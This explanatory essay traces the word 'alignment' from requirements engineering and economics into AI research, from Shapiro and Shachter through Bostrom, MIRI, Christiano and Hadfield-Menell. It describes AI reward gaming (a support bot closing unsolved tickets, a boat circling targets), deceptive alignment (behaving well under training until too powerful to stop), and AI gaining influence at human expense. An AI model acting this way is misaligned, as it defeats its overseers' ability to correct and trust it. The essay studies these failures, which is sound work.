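| Given the domain knowledge, does the specification satisfy the requirements? | Verification | Everyone knows that some customers give up, but the engineers specify closures anyway |
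| Did we find all the requirements? | Validation | Nobody asked whether customers want to be able to reach a person |
| Did we find all the relevant facts about the domain? | Validation | The engineers believe that a closed ticket is a solved problem |

Software engineers arguably had the two validation checks before AI researchers did. In a sentence that many AI researchers could use today, Jackson wrote in 1997 that software may satisfy its specification and yet "the results are not what was intended, and may be disastrous".

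The first check is harder to relate to AI alignment. Easterbrook considers it entirely objective for a conventional program, provided the specification is precise enough, and thinks engineers could automate it. Passing the check is much less reassuring for a bot that learned its goal from examples. The password-reset bot could pass every test on password resets despite having learned the wrong goal. AI researchers later distinguished mistakes in the stated goal, which are failures of "outer" alignment, from mistakes in the learned goal, which are failures of "inner" alignment. Validation corresponds mainly to outer alignment.

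Training also makes old mistakes more dangerous. A lift controller doesn't search for situations where its designers' assumptions are false, so it may run for years before a worn brake makes one of them false. The support bot's training rewarded it for finding such situations, because policy X gets its extra closures from tickets that are closed without the problem being solved.

The use of "validation" also varied. Easterbrook counts the satisfaction argument as part of verification, but Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call it the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in their University of Waterloo course slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*. Armstrong's (2011) conference talk, *Validation: Losing its Differentiation*, included a definition of validation as "ensuring compliance against an original requirement", a check that the car with the automatic handbrake would pass.

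### Alignment with strategy and with testing

Software engineers used "alignment" in two other ways. The first came from management. In the mid-2000s Steven Bleistein, Karl Cox, June Verner and colleagues developed B-SCP, a method that traces the requirements for a computer system back to the firm's business strategy. They described its purpose as "validating strategic alignment", which meant checking that the requirements were aligned with the strategy. The method borrows Jackson's diagrams of problems and their surroundings. An analyst who used it on the support bot might discover that the company had promised its customers personal advice from human experts.

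In software engineering, "alignment" means coordination between the people who define what software must do and the people who test it. *Challenges and Practices in Aligning Requirements with Verification and Validation*, by Bjarnason, Runeson and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this. It takes its definition from the Macmillan dictionary, in which to align activities or systems is to organise them "so that they match or fit well together". It compares requirements work and testing to a pair of bookends that support everything in between. Validation is one of the activities to be aligned, so "alignment" and "validation" cannot mean the same thing in this paper.

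The researchers interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies for about 90 minutes each, over a year starting in May 2009. Each company employed between 50 and 1,000 software developers, and their products included railway traffic systems, vehicle systems and telecoms equipment. The interviewees included managers, developers, testers and people who wrote requirements. Fifteen worked at the largest company and three at each of the others. The researchers broke more than 300 pages of transcripts into short statements, mapped the links between them, and grouped the results into ten challenges.

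Two of the challenges are directly about people, namely sharing goals and perspectives, and cooperating. The other eight are:

- writing good requirements;
- testing well;
- keeping requirements and tests in step when the requirements change;
- matching their levels of detail;
- tracing each requirement to its tests;
- finding enough time;
- managing a mass of documents;
- working with outside suppliers.

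Many of the interviewees' stories describe plain coordination failures. At one telecoms company, testers sometimes didn't know that product managers had deleted a requirement until the updated specification reached them. At the largest company, the requirements and testing departments used different words for the same things. A typical project there once had 14,000 requirements and more than 200,000 test cases. A process manager complained that of every 100,000 tests the company could run, "only 9% of them are relevant".

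Other stories involve a conflict of interest. A product manager at a maker of networking equipment explained that business and development units had their own targets, including schedules, and that people could later see which product had been late. A change that made sense for the business could therefore hurt the developers who had to make it, and telling them sooner would help only a little.

Bjarnason and colleagues concluded that cooperation and communication between people are central to alignment, and that good requirements work is its critical basis. The companies' remedies were mostly ways of getting people to talk. For example, testers reviewed requirements before anyone wrote code, and sat in on decisions to change the requirements. The right amount of paperwork depended on the company. Consultants in small teams could match requirements to tests by discussing them. The railway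 company had to prove to an outside assessor that it had tested every requirement, so it accepted the extra work of keeping a full record of which tests covered which requirements.

The study is good evidence of what practitioners meant by alignment and what they found difficult. It is weaker evidence that alignment leads to better products, because the researchers relied on what people told them and did not measure the results. They also chose not to rank the challenges, because different interviewers followed up on different points.

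One of their findings shows how this kind of alignment can improve without benefiting the customer. When the largest company's software missed its targets for qualities such as performance, the company often changed the requirement to match the software. A test engineer mentioned 22 requirements that "always fail". Lowering those 22 targets would make the requirements and test results agree perfectly without improving the software.

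### Wrong requirements caused by silence

The interviewees usually distinguished a lack of coordination from a wrong requirement. A systems architect at the automotive company said its problem at the time was that requirements were sometimes wrong or incomplete, not that they were poorly aligned with testing. However, one often causes the other. The product manager at the networking company described software that had no bug but made it hard for customers to do what they had intended. The manager explained that if nobody coordinates a product's detailed requirements with its overall concept, the original intention can remain "not solved even though all the requirements are delivered".

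This case belongs in the no/no row of the two-question test. People complained because the product didn't do what the customer meant. The requirements were wrong because the people who understood the concept hadn't talked to the people who wrote the details. A coordination failure therefore caused a value-specification failure, and better alignment in the software engineers' sense would have prevented a misalignment in the AI researchers' sense. Cases like this make it easy to confuse the two meanings.

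### The AI sense arrives

By 2026 requirements engineers were using "alignment" for the fit between a system and what people want from it. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to the satisfaction argument, a relation that "captures alignment between stakeholder requirements R and system behaviour S" under stated assumptions about the environment. The same formula had earlier been called both verification and validation.

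The researchers tested their approach on a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional braking controller. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. They then tried several repairs.

| Repair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A larger detection model | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but detection took 28 per cent longer and the car braked too late at short distances |
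| Retraining on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100 per cent to none in normal weather |
| Retraining on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30 per cent confidence, full braking above 85 per cent | Collisions with children fell from 100 per cent to 8 per cent (2 of 25 runs) |
| More precise requirements, including limits on visibility | Made clear what the system does and does not guarantee |

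Unlike the others, the last repair changes the description and leaves the car as it was. If engineers declare thick fog to be outside the car's operating conditions, the formula holds again, but a child crossing the road in fog is no safer unless the car then stays off the road. The telecoms company did something similar when it lowered its quality targets. Bennaceur and colleagues are aware of this problem. They counted moderate fog as a condition the car should handle, and they want stakeholders to decide which failures are acceptable. But no actual stakeholders took part in the evaluation, so it offers no evidence about how people would decide this. The paper avoids confusing the two senses of alignment mainly by leaving disagreements between people for later research.

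Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that the better AI becomes at writing software from a description, the more important the description becomes. They use "alignment" for the fit between the generated software and people's intentions or the needs of the domain. Their term "Specification Overfitting" describes a program that closely satisfies the written specification but not the broader need, which earlier engineers would have called a failure of validation.

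They treat coordination as a separate matter. In their view, language models do not independently negotiate requirements or resolve conflicts between stakeholders. The article's argument relies on other people's studies, some of them old. In one experiment it cites, GPT-4's accuracy at interpreting regulatory requirements rose from about 41 to 81 per cent when the model was given whole paragraphs instead of single sentences. Newer models may need less help, and a coding agent can ask its user what an ambiguous sentence means. But if the sales and finance departments want different things, the answer will depend on which department the agent asks.

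The two senses appear closest together in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on health monitors by Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues. It refers to ensuring a system's "alignment with human values", which is close to the AI sense. It also refers to aligning goals based on values, such as respect for a patient's consent, with the system's other goals. Here, aligning means making the parts of a design fit together, as in the dictionary definition that Bjarnason and colleagues adopted.

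Their method translates all these goals into rules, which a program then searches for conflicts. In their example, a patient who has agreed to full monitoring switches to partial monitoring while the system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. One rule now requires the tracking to stop and another requires it to continue, so the system gets stuck. Silva Junior and colleagues leave such trade-offs to a separate negotiation among the people concerned. This is necessary because the program can detect that two rules conflict, but not why. The patient and the clinic may want different things, or they may agree and somebody may have written one of the rules badly.

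## How the word entered AI research, 2002 to 2016

The AI sense of "alignment" that requirements engineers were using by 2026 goes back at least to 2002. That year, the programme of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* symposium listed a paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter called "User-Agent Value Alignment". The paper had only 18 citations when someone traced the word's history on an online forum in the early 2020s.

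The word became popular only after 2014, when several people adopted it within a few months. Their drafts and recollections show fairly well how that happened, though the people involved disagree about who chose the word.

### A machine in the agent's place

Shapiro and Shachter began with the principal-agent problem, which they described as delegation in the absence of trust. Economists usually recommend incentives, such as paying the head of support for solved problems. But incentives are hard to design if the two parties perceive the world in different terms, which is especially likely when the agent is a machine with a few sensors and a few possible actions. Shapiro and Shachter set out conditions under which a user could trust such a machine, and proved that a designer can always create those conditions.

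A year later Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, explained the method and described some experiments. They simulated a three-lane motorway with several hundred cars, one of which could learn. They gave this car a single program of permitted manoeuvres, then trained it with four different reward functions:

- The **airport driver** lost reward whenever it departed from its target speed.
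- The **safe driver** lost reward for coming close to a collision, in front or behind.
- The **goldfish driver**, which had an imaginary fishbowl as luggage, lost reward for every change of speed or lane.
- The **reckless driver** also lost reward for departing from its target speed, but gained it for near misses.

The four drivers learned different habits. The safe driver kept the longest distance from the car in front, and the goldfish driver kept the shortest because it resisted changing speed and so tended to creep up on the car ahead. Someone carrying a real fishbowl would presumably not have wanted that, since the program would brake in an emergency to prevent a crash, and the braking would jolt the fish.

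The passenger cares about the water in the bowl, which the car cannot sense, so the designer has to use the car's manoeuvres as a stand-in for it. Shapiro and Gervasio distinguished two kinds of alignment between what the user values and what the machine can represent. **Structural value alignment** holds if the agent can affect the user's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for them) only through features that also affect the agent's reward. **Functional value alignment** holds if the agent always chooses the action the user would prefer.

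A designer can get from the structural kind to the functional kind by setting the rewards correctly. Let *x* be the situation as the agent perceives it and *U* the user's utility. The designer sets the reward for each *x* to the utility the user can expect in that situation:

*R*(*x*) = E[*U* | *x*]

Under structural alignment, once *x* is known, the agent's action *a* makes no further difference to *U*. The expected reward of an action is therefore the same as its expected utility:

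Σ P(*x* | *a*) *R*(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *a*) E[*U* | *x*] = E[*U* | *a*]

The agent and the user then rank the actions in the same order.

The support bot's closure reward fails the structural condition. Under policy X, 40 of every 100 closed tickets are solved problems, and under policy Y, 65 of every 70 are, or about 93 per cent. How the bot closes a ticket therefore matters to the owners but does not affect the reward. The engineers could instead set the reward at 0.40 for a ticket closed with a stock answer, 0.93 for one closed after working on the problem, and zero for one passed to a person. X would then score 100 × 0.40 = 40 and Y would score 70 × 0.93, or about 65. These scores match the numbers of problems solved, so training would favour Y.

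The proof covers any user and any agent because a designer can, if necessary, let the reward depend on everything the agent observes and does. Shapiro and Gervasio called the result the "be all you can be" guarantee, since the user knows before the agent is deployed that it will do everything it can for them. But somebody has to judge how good each situation is for the user, and Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledged that this can be a very large task without good stand-ins. The support bot's engineers, for example, did not know the 40 and 93 per cent figures. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the judgments are, including those about situations nobody has seen yet.

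A follow-up paper for a 2004 symposium described the goal as aligning agents' objective functions with human utility. It attributed the perceived risk of autonomous systems to poor communication of the user's interests, whereas others had attributed it to the systems' lack of skill. This is close to what AI researchers meant by alignment ten years later.

### Bostrom's two principal-agent problems

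The philosopher Nick Bostrom also used the principal-agent problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but he called his subject the "control problem". In chapter 9 he asks how the sponsor of a project to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could ensure that the AI pursues the sponsor's goals. He finds two principal-agent problems. The first is among the humans, because the scientists and programmers may not act in the sponsor's interest. The second is between the project and the AI it builds. The support-bot company had the first problem when it paid the head of support per closure, and the second when everybody wanted policy Y but the reward favoured X.

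Bostrom considered the human problem familiar. It occurs mainly during development, and managers can use standard techniques against it, such as background checks, version control and independent monitors. These take time and money, so developers who believe they are in a close race may skimp on them, possibly with catastrophic results. The AI problem occurs mainly once the system is operating, and it needs new techniques. Testing the system during development would not be enough, because a sufficiently clever AI whose goals differed from its developers' could behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

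He uses "control problem" inconsistently. He introduces it as the unique problem of controlling a superintelligence, then divides "this control problem" into two parts, one about the staff and one about the AI, and finally uses the term only for the part about the AI. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the term covers trouble among the staff.

The human problem is also broader than Bostrom's examples suggest. He allows the sponsor to be anything from one person to "humanity as a whole". A rich investor can run background checks on the programmers, but standard management techniques like this help much less when the sponsor is humanity and the problem includes whether AI companies serve the public. His main example, a disloyal employee who sabotages the project, is a conflict of interest. He says little about coordination failures, in which loyal employees ruin a project by misunderstanding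 one another.

Bostrom did consider using incentives on the AI. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter in August 2014 for the think tank IEET, found one proposal the most interesting. The designers make the AI want certain secret sequences of numbers, or "reward tokens", and hand them out while it cooperates. The first token provides 99 per cent of the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the second provides 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes that its risk of losing the next token is at least 2 per cent if it rebels and less than 1 per cent if it cooperates. If it cooperates, it can expect more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of its maximum satisfaction from the first token alone. Assuming that losing the token would leave it with nothing, it can expect at most 0.98 if it rebels, so it cooperates.

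Bostrom pointed out that the AI might not trust people to keep rewarding it. The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest.

Danaher's summary is evidence of how people used the word just before its meaning changed. He wrote that in ordinary principal-agent problems the interests of principal and agent "are not necessarily aligned", and that paying managers in shares can align them with shareholders. But he discussed the AI in terms of control and containment.

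### From "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did most to spread the name "alignment", but it had long used a different one. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and that it became MIRI in 2012. Yudkowsky called an AI that is generally benevolent and beneficial to humanity a "Friendly AI".

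On 14 November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, published a short essay, *Of myths and moonshine*, on the website Edge. Russell (2014) argued that the danger was that machines might become very good at making decisions, not that they might become conscious. He warned that the goal designers give a machine might not match human values exactly, because those values are so hard to pin down. He called this "the value alignment problem" and thought researchers would have to solve it even for relatively unintelligent machines.

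Russell gave a mathematical reason why a small omission can matter so much. If a system controls *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a self-driving taxi might affect its arrival time, its passenger's comfort and the wear on its brakes, but its goal might depend only on arrival time. If braking harder saves a tenth of a second, the taxi will brake as hard as it can at every junction, regardless of the effect on its passenger and brakes.

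In a later piece for Edge, Russell complained that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in assuming that somebody else supplies the goal. He suggested that machines learn the goal by watching people. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner values coffee, without wanting any itself. Russell's *AI*, a set of slides for a MIRI workshop series, develops this into a game in which only the human knows the goal, so the robot has a reason to ask questions.

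MIRI was drafting a research agenda when Russell's essay came out. By one later account from MIRI's side, the drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, six days after the essay. MIRI's writers were using the adjective before they named their subject with it, since earlier drafts contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so the timing alone doesn't show that the essay prompted the switch.

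MIRI made the agenda public on 23 December with *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They divide the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes.

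To show why reliability is difficult, they describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant.

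MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's phrase partly because teaching a machine what to value is only one part of this agenda, and MIRI did not want people to mistake that part for the whole. A later version of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, renamed that part "Value Specification".

The other reason was that "value alignment" can suggest that humans and AI systems each have values and need to bring them together. At least one person at MIRI saw that this could make specifying a goal sound like negotiating an agreement. MIRI's researchers wanted the machine to fit the humans, and Yudkowsky had used "values" specifically for what humanity truly prefers. Dropping "value" helped only a little, since people also describe departments and allies as "aligned".

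Yudkowsky explained the choice in *AI alignment*, a page he wrote for the online reference work Arbital. "Alignment" should convey pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers must point a rocket once they have built it. "Control problem" sounded to him as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" sounded to him like an optional extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what a bridge is for.

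However, his definition was much broader than his rocket comparison. It covered how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". A rocket can point in the right direction and still do harm if its owners disagree about where to send it. The broad definition arguably brings back the human problem that Bostrom had separated out, and researchers soon argued over narrower definitions, including one from Paul Christiano.

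### Who chose the word, and did it come from management?

Several people credit Russell with the term. A commenter who wrote as a member of MIRI recalled that Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. Arbital credits him with coining "value alignment problem". Others in the same forum discussion remembered Yudkowsky crediting Russell, or asking on Facebook for a good name for the field. But one commenter, who had just co-hosted an event with Russell, reported asking him directly and said Russell denied coining the name of the problem.

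The denial is second-hand, and the commenter did not record the exact question. Russell may have been thinking of "AI alignment", the form MIRI preferred, or he may have heard "value alignment" from somebody else. Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in print twelve years before he did. He could also have passed on a term he did not invent, so both reports may be true. Most likely, Russell brought "value alignment" into the discussion and MIRI shortened it. It is not known whether he knew of the 2002 paper.

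The 2002 paper has a possible connection with management through Shapiro's education. He has a master's degree in AI from MIT and a doctorate in management science and engineering from Stanford, according to SERC's biography, *Daniel Shapiro*. But management science is largely the mathematics of making decisions. Shapiro's argument about alignment uses the economists' account of delegation and a numerical measure of utility, and does not depend on Henderson and Venkatraman's model of strategy and technology.

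The idea more likely came from economics. Shapiro and Shachter began with the principal-agent problem, and Bostrom separately applied it to AI. Christiano later recalled that Rob Bensinger of MIRI, urging him to say "alignment", explained it as Bostrom's principal-agent problem between developers and the AI they build. By his account, the word did not originally cover the principal-agent problem among humans.

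It is harder to show that the word itself came from economics. Economists and management writers already spoke of aligned interests, but by 2014 the phrase was common elsewhere too, and Liberman's searches found "alignment" throughout the research literature. The shared word doesn't establish a source, because an AI researcher could have picked it up from economics, management or everyday uses such as wheel alignment. None of the recollections mentions strategic alignment, or the sociologists Stokes and Hewitt, whose sense of the word was closer. A letter or citation from 2014 might settle the matter.

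A clear link to the economics of incentives appears only after the naming. Hadfield-Menell's slides *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which mention the 2016 Nobel prize in economics as recent news, describe a "misaligned principal agent problem" and cite a 2002 work by Baker. He writes that misalignment between people is fundamental because their objectives differ, while misalignment in AI comes mainly from extrapolation, when a system applies its goal to situations its designers did not consider.

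### How the name spread

Russell's phrase "value alignment" and MIRI's shorter one spread by partly separate routes. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $342,727 for Russell's project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning". The Future of Life Institute, which published that page, also made "Value Alignment" one of its principles for AI and described Russell as having "helped pioneer the idea". In January 2017 the phrase reached the international relations blog Duck of Minerva in *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), whose author had just returned from a conference on beneficial AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also centres on the phrase.

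"AI alignment" spread first among researchers close to MIRI:

| Date | Adoption |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | Yudkowsky adopts "AI alignment" |
| 2016 | Christiano starts using it, and by 2018 has renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" |
| April 2018 | Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, uses it in the first issue of his newsletter |
| July 2018 | The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, takes it as its name |
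| April 2020 | Wikipedia's editors change "motivation control" to "alignment" |
| October 2020 | Brian Christian publishes *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers |

According to the forum post that counted the 2002 paper's citations, almost every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI. The dates are consistent with this, although Gabriel's choice of "value alignment" suggests that Russell also had some independent influence. Russell never used the word consistently. He later wrote about "provably beneficial AI", and by 2019 he had settled on "the problem of control", which is close to the name Bostrom had started with.

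## Definitions of AI alignment and the comparison with contracts, 2016 to the present

Yudkowsky's definition of alignment covered almost anything that would make advanced AI turn out well. In April 2018 Christiano proposed a much narrower one, under which an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021) he called this property "intent alignment", a name that distinguishes it from the broader definitions.

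### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. Suppose the assistant buys apples because they think H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to please H. Learning more about H's tastes would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

The definition therefore leaves out competence. A support bot that tries to settle a billing dispute but misreads the invoice is still aligned. The definition also doesn't specify who H is. If the head of support orders a policy to earn himself a bonus, the bot that tries to carry it out is aligned with him, whatever the owners think. The definition also doesn't cover what happens when many people use aligned systems at once, as when airlines' honest rebooking bots all book passengers onto the same trains and fill them.

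Christiano left some problems out of his definition of alignment because he thought them less urgent and expected them to need different techniques. In the online discussion that followed, Wei Dai objected that this made some important problems look minor, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by AI. He also thought MIRI had used the word in a broader sense first, so listeners could misunderstand anyone who called alignment the most urgent problem. Christiano conceded that a definition was the wrong place to argue about priorities, but he kept his definition because he wanted a name for the specific problem it described.

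Both senses stayed in use. A later participant had given up on a uniform definition and suggested that people specify "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference mattered. Even "outcome alignment" turned out to be ambiguous. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit tells an AI to order cigarettes. What the smoker wants the AI to do conflicts with what the smoker wants in life, so there are four things "aligned" could mean:

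| | What the person wants the AI to do | The person's true goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The AI tries to achieve it** | Intent alignment | No agreed name |
| **The AI does achieve it** | Outcome alignment, for some | Outcome alignment, for others |

### Outer and inner alignment

"Trying" is hard to define for a neural network. Christiano warned against assuming that a system is trying to achieve the objective its designers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but few people try to have as many children as they can.

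Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used the same analogy and named the gaps it reveals. Training is a search through possible versions of a network for one that scores well on what they call the base objective, such as a reward. Sometimes the resulting network also searches, considering possible plans and picking those that score well by a criterion of its own, which they call the mesa-objective ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective emerges from training as whatever criterion produced good scores.

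A goal can therefore go wrong in two places:

intended goal → base objective → mesa-objective

Outer alignment means closing the gap at the first arrow, and inner alignment means closing the gap at the second. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. All the doors in training happen to be red. The base objective is

*O*(base) = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise,

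but in these mazes the agent would get exactly the same scores from

*O*(alt) = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

Training does not distinguish between the two. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, the agent may head for the door, or it may navigate skilfully to the furniture. An outer gap would be a different mistake, such as rewarding the agent for reaching any door when the programmers want it to leave the building and one of the doors leads to a cupboard.

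In the most worrying inner failure, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the network has learned what the base objective is and pursues it during training only as a means to some other end. The programmers would then see no warning in its scores.

Strictly speaking, a system can have an inner alignment problem only if it searches for ways to meet an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without any such search, and the password-reset bot may likewise have learned to close tickets without one. It would be hard to tell from the bot's behaviour whether it was searching. "Goal misgeneralisation" is the safer term when nobody knows how the model works internally.

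"Value-specification failure" covers both gaps. MIRI had used "Value Specification" more narrowly, for roughly the outer part. Neither use includes incompetence or quarrels over whose goal it should be. The support bot shows how the terms fit together:

| Case | Is the bot trying to do what its operator wants? | Gap | Value-specification failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The engineers reward closures, and the bot closes tickets | No | Outer | Yes |
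| The engineers reward solved problems, but the bot learns to close tickets | No | Inner, if the bot searches for ways to close them | Yes |
| The bot tries to settle a dispute but misreads the invoice | Yes | None | No, incompetence |
| The head of support orders policy X for the bonus | Yes, if the head is the operator | None | No, a conflict of interest |

The two gaps can also cancel out. A bot rewarded for closures might by luck learn to solve problems, and would then be intent aligned despite the faulty reward.

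### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Christiano's definition does not specify why the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. A plumber tries to fix a stranger's sink because the stranger is paying, while a friend may do it because they want the sink fixed too. Both count as aligned under the definition, but the plumber will stop if the stranger stops paying. Economists and lawyers have spent decades studying cases like the plumber's, in which one person works for another in return for payment.

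*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the economic theory of incomplete contracts to AI. The ideal way to align a human agent with a principal is what economists call a complete contingent contract, which sets out what the agent will receive for every action in every possible situation and which a court or someone else can enforce. Hardly anyone can write such a contract, because even simple agreements leave things out. For example, a farmer's promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

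Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons:

| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward has gaps |
| --- | --- |
| The parties cannot think of every situation | Neither can the designers |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | So does more engineering |
| A court could not observe or verify what happened | Nobody knows how to make a system learn the right reward |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designers expect to revise the reward |
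| The parties expect a judge to fill the gap | The designers leave the gap for somebody else to fill |

OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such errors in specifying rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should ask which incomplete reward works best, as economists ask which incomplete contract works best.

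Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a stronger incentive can make things worse when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each repair encourages them to find faults that aren't there. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly but can't easily reward it for being considerate to other drivers, so they may need to weaken the reward for speed.

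The advice applies only partly to AI training. Teachers on a fixed salary still teach because they have other reasons to, but a model can't learn from a reward that stays the same whatever it does.

Another solution from economics is to sell the business to the agent, who then keeps the profits and so has an incentive to run it well. The equivalent for an AI would be to give it the true human utility function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that doing this is already the central problem of alignment. Selling the business works for people because the new owner already wants money.

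"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018) uses "alignment" far more broadly than Christiano did that year. It calls an AI misaligned whenever the reward it acts on differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans", and it counts unfair hiring algorithms, the difficulty of combining many people's preferences, and market failures as alignment problems. An AI that faithfully served one selfish owner would be aligned by Christiano's definition but misaligned by this one. The broader usage has a long history in economics, but it applies the same word to conflicts between people and to errors in a machine's goal.

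### The boxes and the vase

The paper's main example, which comes from earlier work by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. One day a vase is in the way. Suppose the robot can move 20 boxes an hour if it goes straight through the vase and 18 if it goes round. With a reward of 1 per box, it earns 20 an hour by breaking the vase and 18 by avoiding it, so it breaks the vase.

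Now suppose the owner hires a person on the same terms, at $1 a box, with a contract that doesn't mention vases. If the worker expects breaking the vase to cost her the equivalent of $50, going straight through is worth 20 − 50 = −$30 to her and the detour is worth $18, so she takes the detour. The $50 isn't in the contract. It stands for the consequences she expects, such as a bill for the damage, a bad reference, the owner's anger and her own embarrassment.

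Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Some come from courts and others from custom. Implied terms also protect the worker. If the owner locks her out of the building, no court will require her to finish the job. Both sides can sign an incomplete contract without much fear because they can roughly predict how others would fill its gaps.

An engineer could subtract 50 points whenever a robot moving boxes breaks a vase, but tomorrow the obstacle may be a laptop or a cat. Penalising every change to the room would not work either, because the robot's job is to change the room. The right penalty also depends on the circumstances. Breaking the vase matters little if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an AI to predict how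 the community would judge an action and to penalise the action according to the predicted disapproval, rather than follow a programmed list of norms.

Predicting what the owner wants has become much easier since 2018. Desai and Riedl (2026) observe in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that large language models bring a great deal of general knowledge about how people do things. Such a model could easily work out that the owner wants the vase intact. But they add that this knowledge doesn't solve the alignment problem. The robot also has to give the owner's wishes enough weight to forgo two boxes an hour. People don't always do this either, especially when they are unobserved.

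### Do more capable agents take more?

If hiring a person is a good model for using an AI, economists' results might help predict how badly things could go. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument against Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue poor proxies for what people want and gradually gain influence at human expense. This seemed to Hanson like a claim about "agency rents", which are what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to persuade them to do the job. A plumber who bills three hours for two hours' work, knowing that the customer can't tell, collects a rent of one hour's pay. Hanson thought Christiano was predicting that rents would grow enormously as agents became more capable, and he saw no reason to expect that from economists' studies of agency.

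In 2020 two researchers reviewed those studies and concluded that they did not contradict Christiano, but did not support him much either. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large rents. AI systems might collect ordinary rents and cause harm later by using the influence they had gained. The reviewers compared this to an agent who spends their earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal, which is clearly bad for the principal but is not an agency rent.

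The models were even less help with the sudden accidents that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, in which an AI does something catastrophic that its designers never imagined. In nearly all of them, the principal knows every action open to the agent, so such surprises cannot happen. Economists often model principals who know less than their agents, but seldom principals who also reason less well. The reviewers searched extensively and consulted several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers of that kind. The reviewers thought new models could at least estimate the rents. Harder tasks tend to raise them, but competition could lower them, because an AI is much easier to copy than a skilled worker.

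Hanson replied that the reviewers had misstated his view. He said he had argued only that those who expected AI to be radically different should have to make the case for it, not that the literature proved rents would stay small. He added that critics can accuse any theory of relying on unproven assumptions, and that real employers are often unaware of what their agents could do. The reviewers also corrected their claim that agents would inevitably get some rents, after Dai pointed to a standard model in which the agent gets none, despite conflicting interests and imperfect monitoring, because the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

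Hanson is right that a shortage of suitable models is not evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety either. Two papers are too few to settle how a less capable principal would fare.

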